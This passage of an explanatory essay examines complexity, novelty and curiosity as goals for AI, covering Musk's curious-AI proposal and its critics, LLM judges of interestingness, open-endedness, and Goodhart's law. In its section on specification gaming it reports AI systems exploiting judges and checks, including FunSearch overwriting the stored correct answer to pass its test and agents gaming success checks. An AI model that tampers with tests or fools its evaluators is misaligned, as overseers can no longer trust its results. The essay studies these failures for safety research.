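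The complexity of human values does not imply that a more complex world is better for people. A wedding cake needs a long recipe, but a longer recipe does not make a better cake. If a definition of what people value takes 1,000 bytes, there are 2^8,000 possible files of that length. Nearly all of them are about as complex as the correct definition, and they describe nothing that anyone wants.

### An ethics of organised complexity

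The value of complexity therefore needs its own defence, and Vidal and Delahaye offer one in *Universal Ethics*. They want a standard that any agent, including a robot or an alien, could use to value any physical object. They point out that we could not use an ethics concerned only with humans to judge whether it would be bad to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life.

They measure organised complexity by Bennett's logical depth. In their view, an object deserves protection if it took a long history to produce and would be hard to rebuild. They derive three imperatives:

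- Preserve the organised complexity that already exists.
- Augment it by creating more.
- Recursively promote it, by supporting whatever preserves and augments it.

A mathematician who proves a new theorem adds complexity. Publishing the theorem in a book makes it less likely to be lost. Founding a library protects the book, and helping a government that funds libraries protects the library. A library's security system has little complexity of its own, but it is valuable because it helps protect the complexity in the books.

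Vidal and Delahaye cite an earlier, related idea from the biologist Jacques Monod, whose "ethic of knowledge" called for institutions to defend and enlarge "the transcendent kingdom of ideas, of knowledge, and of creation". They extend Monod's respect for ideas to everything with a long enough history.

Vidal and Delahaye's principle explains why killing a person is wrong, because it destroys a unique product of genes, learning and experience. It also explains why losing the last members of a species is worse than losing the same number of a common one, and why burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred. The principle gives a symphony value in itself, which an ethics based only on happiness struggles to do. People often prefer an airport novel to one by a Nobel prize-winner, but Vidal and Delahaye reply that someone who had to destroy the last copy of one of them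 could still keep the harder book.

The principle says less about how complexity should be shared out. Suppose a policy could give two communities depths of 10 and 10, or of 1 and 25. Vidal and Delahaye list several rules for comparing such outcomes, and the rules disagree:

| Rule | Depths of 10 and 10 | Depths of 1 and 25 | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the depths | 20 | 26 | Unequal |
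| Look only at the lowest | 10 | 1 | Equal |
| Look only at the highest | 10 | 25 | Unequal |
| Multiply the depths | 100 | 25 | Equal |

Another rule is to measure the depth of everything together, so that two identical books count for little more than one. Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the rules, and fairly point out that an ethics of happiness has the same problem. But choosing between them requires a view about fairness, which depth doesn't provide. They also accept that their principle, read strictly, seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. They answer that equal rights fit best with democracy and help society work efficiently. This makes equality useful for producing complexity, so that argument for it would fail if inequality produced more.

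### Three test worlds

Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the growth of organised complexity could replace happiness as what utilitarians maximise. They also say that a universal ethics should justify the values all societies share, which condemn murder, theft and lying and favour health, friendship, honesty and freedom. We can therefore test their principle against their own standard by asking which worlds it would favour and whether people who hold those values could accept them.

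A world full of suffering could also be complex, with an intricate history of persecution, feuds and grief. Vidal and Delahaye say that hurting people is bad because it makes them less effective and damages their structural richness. That is true of many injuries, but a miserable life can be as intricate as a happy one, and great misery has produced a large literature. They compare a dictatorship with a democracy of about the same complexity by asking which would create more in future. They write that people should prefer totalitarian societies if those proved better at creating, though they believe democracies do better. Their case against dictatorship therefore depends on democracies being more productive, and the suffering counts only through its effects.

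Free and contented people may be the best source of complexity today, but a superintelligence may have better sources available. Arbital makes a similar point about happiness and freedom. A weak AI trying to maximize happiness may give people more freedom because this makes them a little happier. A much stronger one would get more happiness from a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and would have no reason to give people freedom.

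In a world where people live contentedly in villages, much as their grandparents did, each new life closely resembles earlier ones. If the AI measures the depth of everything together, each of these lives adds very little. If it adds up each person's depth separately, the lives count in full, but the AI would still favour replacing the villagers with more elaborate beings. Neither method gives any weight to the villagers' contentment.

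In the last world, intricate libraries and machines still work, but nobody is left to feel or understand anything. Vidal and Delahaye explicitly conclude that deeply complex inanimate objects have value. One of their examples is the blockchain behind Bitcoin, a shared record of transactions that they consider deep because it took enormous computation to produce. Most of that computation is repeated guessing that makes the record hard to forge. By this standard, an empty planet would keep gaining value as long as its machines kept extending such a record.

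Someone might reasonably prefer an empty planet with intact libraries to one covered in dust. That preference is enough to give complexity some value of its own, but it doesn't show that more complexity could make up for the loss of everyone who might have used the libraries. A system that maximised complexity alone would accept that loss whenever doing so increased complexity.

### Novelty as one value among several

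Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that a good future needs something like novelty. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he says he thinks that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. Without boredom, people might replay a single best experience for ever. But the same argument rules out novelty as the only goal, because a civilisation that made endless discoveries with no sympathy, or with nobody conscious of them, would also have lost most of that value.

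Human boredom is also selective. People do not tire of breathing, and a scientist who enjoys discovery does not tire of changing beliefs in response to evidence. But people do tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky's rough rule is that people should seek novelty at a level between the basic processes that keep them going and the general activities that make them who they are. Something is new in this sense if it contains a learnable element that earlier insights did not cover.

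Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system need not develop a taste for novelty. Every agent has to divide its time between trying new methods and using the best one it knows, but an efficient agent explores only as much as its goal requires. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 100 days and can make 100 clips a day. If one day of research would raise output by 10 clips a day, the agent gives up 100 clips and gains 990 over the remaining 99 days. With 10 days left, a day of research that would add one clip a day gains only 9 clips and gives up more than 100, so the agent stops researching and uses its best method until the end.

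A designer can get round this problem by rewarding novelty directly, so that the system values exploration for its own sake. But the system would still need a human sense of what counts as the same. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find every new shade of pixel refreshing, and whose civilisation would look endlessly repetitive to people. Other aliens might tire of things so quickly that they never played a game long enough to get good at it.

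People also disagree about how much novelty is right. One commenter on the essay doubts that it describes human boredom, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Another says it would waste resources to supply ever more elaborate games to people who enjoy bowling or can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times. An AI that maximised novelty would have no reason to let these people keep playing the games they already enjoy.

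### Would competition keep boredom alive?

Some of Yudkowsky's critics think he worries too much about a single AI with no rivals. They argue that when many agents compete, they keep changing the environment, and an agent that settles into a routine loses to others that keep learning. The critics see the same pattern in animals. Parrots and dogs, which suffer from monotony, live fairly long lives in varied conditions and have to learn. Spiders and sea urchins, which don't seem to get bored, live in a narrower range of conditions.

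Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a newer version of this argument in a December 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop. He argues that human values are not arbitrary, because they come from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until they run short of resources. He credits this competition with producing all the complexity of life. He also thinks rivals band together against anyone who tries to take over, which would help keep the competition going.

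The argument gives a reason to expect exploration to continue, perhaps for a very long time in a universe with so much to explore, but less reason to expect minds that enjoy exploring. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* argues that a trained AI with enough strategic skill needs no built-in curiosity or playfulness, because it can work out when to explore or play. Competition would then preserve the behaviour without the feeling that Yudkowsky cares about. The argument also gives no reason to expect that humans would be protected, since they would probably be the slowest learners in a contest among superintelligent machines.

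### Musk's case for a curious AI

Elon Musk, who launched the company xAI in 2023, has proposed keeping people safe from AI by building one that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible. In public remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming a moral code, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that teaching an AI to be good would make it easy to flip into being bad.

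In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported him arguing that expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness" helps people to understand the universe. Musk developed the case in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. By then the argument had roughly these steps:

1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and an AI that follows this mission must be curious about everything in it.
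2. Understanding requires intelligence, and in Musk's view consciousness, so the AI will want more of both, and of more kinds.
3. A future in which humanity develops is more interesting than one with only rocks. Mars is "kind of boring" compared with the earth.
4. Eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots or solar panels, and would destroy the information associated with humanity.
5. The AI will therefore preserve humanity and want to see it grow.

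Musk told Patel that these are only probabilities, and that trying is better than not trying. He thinks AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans couldn't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. His argument is about what such a system would choose to do with people once it no longer had to obey them.

### Does curiosity lead to wanting people?

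Alexander doubts that developers could produce the kind of curiosity they intend. They can reward an AI for acting curious and penalise it for acting incurious, but many goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. He imagines an AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate. An AI that was curious only about existing things might forbid people to have children, because children would make the world harder to keep track of, and other AIs might prefer random noise to people.

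Alexander accepts that every AI developer has this problem. He thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve, because companies can practise on obedient AIs by giving them office work, while a maximally curious AI has no obvious everyday use. He adds that people could later tell an obedient AI to stop, but could not call off a maximally curious AI's curiosity.

Truth-seeking does not help much here. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so someone can be rigorous about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system do not necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but it does not refute Patel's point, because they did accurate physics and still helped their regimes.

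In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, questions Musk's mission of understanding the universe. He argues that the mission requires humans if they are the ones who must understand it, but has little need for them if any mind will do, because Musk expects AIs to be conscious and much more intelligent. Musk says a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, but the AI could answer that most easily if humanity went nowhere. Mowshowitz also notes that Musk switches between two goals, understanding the universe and observing as many interesting things as possible. These differ because a simpler universe is easier to understand but has less in it to observe.

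### More interesting than what?

Patel asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Nearly everyone would agree, but an AI that maximises interest has more than two options. Musk has argued for

interest(humanity) > interest(bare rock)

and his conclusion requires

interest(humanity) ≥ interest(any other use of the same matter)

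If rocks score 1 for interestingness and humanity scores 100, an AI rewarded for interestingness will build something that scores 1,000 instead if it can. Patel raised this objection during the interview, saying people are less interesting than what the AI could turn them into. Alexander suggests a race of intelligent lizard-people, which the AI might find more attractive after studying humans for a thousand years. Mowshowitz says Musk has to compare humanity with every alternative, including using the energy to expand through space.

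Musk replied that a few more identical robots would be less interesting than humanity. This is a reason against making endless paperclips, or many copies of anything else. But Patel and Mowshowitz both point out that the AI could make its robots different from one another. Patel suggested a million varieties.

A better defence is that the AI could fill other star systems with new kinds of robot and leave the earth to humans, as Patel also suggested. It would give up little by doing so, because the earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light. This is probably the strongest form of Musk's point about the few extra solar panels. But a new superintelligence would start on the earth, and at first the planet's energy and materials would be nearly everything it had. Sparing the earth would mean giving up the most at that stage, which is also when people would be least able to resist.

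A curious AI could also run out of things to learn from people. Suppose it learns 1,000 units of information from watching humanity for a century, and half as much in each century after that, while the best alternative use of the earth would teach it 10 units every century. Watching people is the better choice for seven centuries, but in the eighth it yields only 7.8 units, and an AI that maximises learning would switch to the alternative. This might never happen if human culture kept producing surprises at a steady rate. Musk seems to assume it would when he says the AI would want to see how humanity develops, but rewarding an AI for learning does not make that assumption true.

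The AI might not need living people even while it was still interested in them. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and run simplified simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then take the earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. The information Musk wants to save would still exist after the people were gone, as it did in the sealed archive that scored as well as a civilisation under sbenthall's formula.

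### Preserving people and treating them well

Being interesting does not guarantee good treatment. Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is rarely good for the flies. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half.

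An AI that values complexity might also care about the wrong part of people. Alexander suggests that if the way fingerprints form turned out to be more complex than anything in human culture, the AI could grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone on nutrient sludge. Mowshowitz asks whether people would enjoy a world that an AI had arranged to make them as interesting to it as possible.

Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people have chosen to protect chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk expected more, and said he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, not to forget to expand human consciousness. But an instruction to look after people is a separate goal from curiosity, and if the good outcome depends on that instruction, curiosity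 alone is not enough to protect them.

Musk's worry about imposing somebody's morality has some merit, and Alexander shares it. But choosing curiosity for everyone is also a decision about what an AI should value. Alexander found little evidence for the fear that a moral AI would flip into its opposite. He notes that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and in his experience it refused to praise Hitler. If such reversals did happen, a curious AI could also flip into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

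Musk is right that an AI that wants to learn about the world has a reason not to destroy irreplaceable things before it has studied them. A paperclip maximiser has that reason only where studying people would help it make paperclips. The reason is strongest when people still surprise the AI, the AI gives up little by sparing them, and no scan or simulation could teach it as much. Under those conditions, curiosity might delay a catastrophe, but it gives people no claim to freedom or a good life, and it protects them less as the AI comes to understand them.

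## Can human or model judgement decide what is interesting?

Musk's plan depends on an AI finding the same things interesting as people do, and no formula described so far guarantees that. Instead of a formula, the reward can come from a *judge*, a person or model that decides what is interesting. In Picbreeder, the judges were people, who chose the pictures they liked. But people are too slow to judge millions of candidates, so researchers have turned to language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about what is interesting or boring.

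### How OMNI chooses tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to train an agent on an endless range of tasks in a simulated world. Most of these tasks are too hard for the agent, and many of the rest hardly differ from one another. Rewarding learning progress steers the agent away from tasks that are too hard, but not from repetitive ones. An agent could keep learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways forever, making a little progress each time.

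OMNI chooses what the agent should practise in four steps:

1. The program regularly tests the agent on each task and corrects its success rate for what an agent acting at random would achieve. It keeps two running averages of the result, one of which responds more slowly.
2. The gap between the two averages measures learning progress, with extra weight for tasks the agent rarely completes. A fall in success counts as well as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
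3. The program gives a language model a description of the world and a list of tasks the agent already does well. It asks which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
4. The program multiplies the weight of every task that the model calls boring by 0.001, then picks tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose an agent is making equal progress on ten tasks. One is making a stone pickaxe, and the other nine are collecting different amounts of wood. If the program chooses tasks by learning progress alone, the agent spends 10% of its practice on the pickaxe. If the model labels the nine wood tasks boring, that share rises to over 99%.

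Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 of its tasks as interesting, then added 90 tasks that only repeated those, such as collecting five pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a small grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks made up of instructions such as going to an object or opening a door.

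The last world, AI2-THOR, is a realistic kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine.

The researchers compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with choosing them by learning progress alone, training ten agents with each method. The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

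| World | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents even learned more of the repetitive tasks, probably because making tools requires collecting the same materials many times. The gain in BabyAI was small in absolute terms because most tasks remained too hard for the agents. The average success rate over all tasks rose from 0.59% with learning progress alone to 0.75% with OMNI.

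To test the judge, the researchers replaced the language model with an oracle that had the right answers, and it made almost no difference. But they had created the boring tasks themselves with simple rules, by repeating a task, joining two tasks together, or giving one task two names. The result shows that a language model can recognise tasks that add nothing new, which is easier than deciding which of two quite different skills is more worth learning. The kitchen experiment doesn't isolate judgements of interest either, because GPT-4 was choosing tasks that were both learnable and interesting, while the other two methods used random tasks that were mostly too hard.

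OMNI used its judge, a model of what people find interesting, only to guide the search for tasks, so a bad verdict wasted some training time. Zhang and colleagues expected trouble if developers instead trained a program to invent tasks that the judge rated as interesting, because a high rating might then stop being a sign that a task was interesting. They suggested updating the judge with more human verdicts.

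Later systems have left more of the decisions to models. The AI Scientist, which researchers at Sakana AI and two universities introduced in 2024, uses language models to propose research ideas in machine learning, run the experiments, write the papers and review them. Its developers report in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that it produced hundreds of papers in a week, and one paper from the project has since passed peer review for a workshop. Another of its papers proposed using Kolmogorov complexity to study *grokking*, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise. Months later, human researchers published a deeper and better study of much the same idea. This suggests that the system can propose ideas researchers care about, but one match among hundreds of papers is weak evidence that it can identify which of its ideas are good.

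### Do models and people agree?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how people and language models judge mathematics problems. Each of 63 people rated ten problems from a set of 18 for interest and difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were variations on competition problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

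The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation (R²) in people's average ratings of interest. When the researchers split the people into two halves, each half's ratings accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as another group of people would.

The models were worse at reproducing the range of people's opinions. Turning one half of the human ratings for a problem into the other half would mean moving each rating by an average of 9.5 points. By the same measure, single models were between 12.4 and 21.9 points from the human ratings. GPT-5 was among the furthest away, at 21.2, while the much smaller Mistral 7B was the closest. Pooling a few well-chosen models reduced the distance to about 9 points. A search steered by one model could therefore discard problems that some people would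 find fascinating, even if the model predicted the average rating well.

Models also tended to treat hard problems as interesting. On average, a person's difficulty ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in that person's interest ratings, compared with at least 90% for reasoning models. A search that relied on such a judge might produce harder and harder problems without making them more interesting. The models' reasons for finding a problem interesting also matched people's only weakly, so a model that agrees with people on one set of problems may stop agreeing when the problems change.

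High agreement can also mean very little. *Visual Interestingness Decoded (2025)* reports that people and models such as GPT-4o mostly agreed about whether pictures were interesting, but both said yes to almost all of them. Two judges who each said yes at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of the pictures, and neither would filter out much. The study suggests that people and models look for something interesting in a picture when asked directly whether it is interesting. OMNI's question is more useful because it includes a list of what the agent can already do.

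Both studies used ordinary problems and pictures, not ones found by searching millions of candidates for those that a model overrates. The results therefore don't show how well the agreement would hold for examples found that way.

### Interesting to whom?

Judges can differ because they know different things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, account for this by calling a system open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable for that observer.

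Suppose a system produces a sequence of items, such as aircraft designs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E[…] be the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In other words, for someone who stops learning today, there is always a more surprising item to come. The system is learnable if

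for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more of the earlier items always makes a later one easier to predict. An engineering student studying the aircraft might make errors like these:

| Designs seen so far | Error on design 4 | Error on design 5 | Error on design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The designs are novel because the errors grow from left to right, and learnable because the errors shrink from top to bottom. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that requiring an improvement every time is strict, and suggest a weaker version in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise.

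Television static fails the test because, once the observer knows the odds, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The encryption device that defeated compression progress should fail for the same reason, since learning one secret key doesn't help predict the next.

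The definition represents interest only through the choice of ℓ. For example, a research student reading a paper tries to predict the method but not the font, so only surprises in the method count. Someone still has to decide which features matter, as with the behaviour descriptions in novelty search, and the observer must fix that choice before seeing the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's products, invent a novel and learnable sequence of its own, and call the system open-ended.

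The same aircraft designs may be novel and learnable to a student, novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, and clear but familiar to an alien that knows far more about flight. AlphaGo, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, was open-ended for expert players, who could learn from its surprising moves. A perfect player would never find anything new in its play, while an average player would eventually stop learning from watching more games.

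A system can also stop being open-ended after a time. The game-playing agent AdA learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues argue that humans should be the most important observers for safety. An AI with a better memory might keep finding its own work novel and learnable long after people could no longer follow it. They use the term *proxy observer* for a model inside the system that guides it on people's behalf, as the language model does in OMNI. This works only while the proxy remains a good substitute for people, and its judgements may drift if it learns from the system's output.

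### Novel, learnable and harmful

The definition covers how well an observer can predict something, but not whether it is good. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a student who follows another laboratory's papers. Suppose that laboratory studies poisons, and each paper describes a poison more lethal than the student could have predicted. The earlier papers help the student understand each new one, so the work is both novel and learnable, as the definition requires. Explaining the work more clearly would make it more learnable and also easier to misuse.

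Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, give a similar example of a system whose later scientific discoveries might enable people to make dangerous biological agents. They therefore measure harm separately. If h(A) is the harm that item A would do and M is what the observer has learned so far, then

risk = E[ h(A) | M ]

and an item is acceptable if its risk is below a chosen limit. They point out that when a system keeps producing less predictable things, passing a safety check today may reveal little about what it will produce later.

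An open-ended system need not become harmful. A composer whose symphonies grew steadily stranger could satisfy the same definition. But the two conditions don't distinguish the composer from the poison laboratory, so another criterion is needed. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat safety as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building.

### Passing the test without doing the task

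A human or model judge could in principle supply what the definition leaves out by rejecting the poisons and keeping the symphonies. The judge would then have to withstand a system that gets more reward by fooling it. Dharna and colleagues describe several systems that satisfied a measure of novelty, diversity or approval without doing what their designers wanted.

Human judgement failed in an experiment with a robot claw. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the claw seemed closer to grasping an object. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

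Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* by rewarding it for screens unlike any it had seen before. It quickly learned to leave the first room, then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new combinations of pixels. Whidden then required screens to differ more to earn a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

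In another project, Sumeet Batra and colleagues looked for as many ways as possible for a humanoid robot to move. They sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls. They had assumed that the robot couldn't move with its feet almost never touching the ground. But it fell over and pushed itself along on its hips with its feet in the air, which was a new way to move, though most people wouldn't call it walking.

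In the other cases, the judges are models. ACES, a program that generates programming puzzles, aimed to collect puzzles for every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote each puzzle, and another labelled the skills needed to solve it. When the researchers started the program with only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments that described its simple code as requiring advanced skills. The labelling model copied these descriptions, so the collection appeared to fill with sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

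Rainbow Teaming searched for varied prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. A second model scored each response by the probability that it was unsafe. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the second model rated safe responses as unsafe, and the archive of saved prompts filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit.

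An OpenAI team had a similar problem when it accidentally over-optimised a language model against a learned measure of positive sentiment. The model steered every story it continued towards a wedding party. At least once, it broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

In one case from the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent exploited a loophole in the game's own check for success, not a flaw in a model's judgement. Martin Klissarov and colleagues rewarded the agent using a language model's judgements of what counts as progress in the game, and tested whether it could reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It appeared to succeed 40% of the time, but it had stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that caused hallucinations. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle,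 the check recorded a success. The researchers think the language model's approval may have helped the agent explore well enough to find this loophole, which earlier agents had missed.

A program that keeps whatever earns a new label or a higher score will keep a misleading comment as readily as a good puzzle, so these systems could deceive without intending to. Most of the problems were easy to fix once people noticed them, but each fix addressed a particular weakness, such as missing depth cues or misleading comments.

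### Verification and human selection

Dharna and colleagues think scientists can filter out such false successes through proof, experiment, replication and expert scrutiny. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, for example, searched for large sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a straight line. A language model wrote programs to choose the points, and separate code checked the sets. When researchers noticed a symmetry in the best programs, they narrowed the search to symmetric sets and soon found much larger ones. This was the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known minimum size of the largest possible set.

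The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments. He expected the equipment to allow at most nine dimensions of entanglement (a quantum link between particles), but the program found ten. Krenn and his supervisor took several days to work out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had connected to this kind of problem. They extended the idea by hand, and other groups have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions in experiments.

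In both cases, people could check the result without trusting the program that found it, but the checking code may still need protection. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, recalls that the system found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed that answer to make the test easier to pass.

Checks also have to come before the system acts. A learning system controlling a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the researchers not to use that strategy again, but it had already run on the real reactor.

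The 26 accounts can't show how often verification and human selection work, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising and people could report only the exploits they noticed. The successes also depended on people to decide what was worth finding. Code can confirm that no three points lie in a line, but no similar test can confirm that the result matters. Mishra and colleagues point out that FunSearch and similar systems have relied on people to set their targets or design the rules that guide them.

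Human review becomes harder as systems produce more. If the AI Scientist wrote 300 papers in a week and a careful review took a day, 60 people would have to work full time to keep up. Dharna and colleagues accept that people can't manually inspect everything more capable models may produce, but the automated defences they suggest would again rely on proxies.

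## How much harm comes from optimising an imperfect measure, and what limits it?

Any score of what is worth having is partly wrong, whether it comes from a formula, a person or a language model. Some errors only waste effort, while others lead a system to do serious damage. The harm depends on how hard the system optimises the score and on the kind of errors in it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a score into two parts:

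U = V + X

The score U is the true value V of an outcome plus an error X. In a complexity score, X includes anything that adds complexity without adding value, such as random bits or pointless computation. X is negative for good things that score too low, such as a contented village. A system that searches for a high U tends to find outcomes where both V and X are high.

In the simplest case, value and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected value of an outcome with score U is then

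E[V | U] = U × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If value and error vary equally, an outcome that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. If the error's variance is four times as large, it is worth 2. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better outcome on average, so serious harm requires something else to go wrong.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

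*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break the measure's connection with the goal. The simple case above is *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for the measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is the easiest of the four to correct, because a coach who knows how loosely height predicts skill can allow for it.

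*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which follows one relationship with height near the ground and another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Extremal Goodhart is probably the main threat to complexity measures. Complexity is a fair sign of value among the things people normally come across, since forests, books and cities are all complex. But the highest scores go to noise, or to structure that nobody could find, and a discount worked out from forests and books doesn't account for these cases.

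In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that breaks the correlation between it and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without teaching students anything. Complexity is often a by-product of something valuable, so someone can produce it without producing the valuable thing, as they would by printing the kind of deep records that a civilisation leaves behind.

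*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. The encryption device that defeated compression progress works in much the same way, because the agent makes puzzles to earn a reward for solving them.

Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal effects, so they can make a search rule fail. Causal and adversarial effects require an agent to act, so they are mainly a danger when complexity is the agent's goal. They can also appear in a search when a language model generates the candidates, as happened with the misleading comments in the puzzle collection.

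### Picking the best of many options

The damage done by selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a program compares n options and keeps the one with the highest score. Each option's value comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its error is independent of its value and has the same mean and standard deviation.

In the *thin-tailed* version, the error also follows a bell curve, and an error above 10 occurs about once in 10^23 options. In the *heavy-tailed* version, the error follows a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and an error above 10 occurs about once in 4,800 options. The table gives averages for the winning option.

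| Options compared | Thin tails: score | Thin tails: value | Heavy tails: score | Heavy tails: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.44 | 80.8 | 0.06 |

With thin tails, half of the winner's score is always real value, and comparing more options keeps helping, though slowly. With heavy tails, the winner's value peaks at about 1.3 when the program compares a few dozen options, then falls back towards 0, the value of an option picked at random. The winner among a million options is almost always an ordinary one with an enormous error. The two versions look nearly the same with ten options, so a test that small would not reveal the problem.

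El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tails of the error's distribution. The failure in the table is only weak, because the search ends up no better than chance. But the table assumes that error and value are independent, and when resources are limited, increasing the error often uses resources that value depends on. A disk full of random bits takes up matter and energy that people could have used, so a very high error can push value well below zero.

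### The "catastrophic Goodhart" result

Kwa and colleagues studied what this means for training language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward from it. To stop the language model exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is based on the *KL divergence*,

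KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives to output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model gave to it. Picking the best of ten outputs, for example, costs about 1.4 by this measure.

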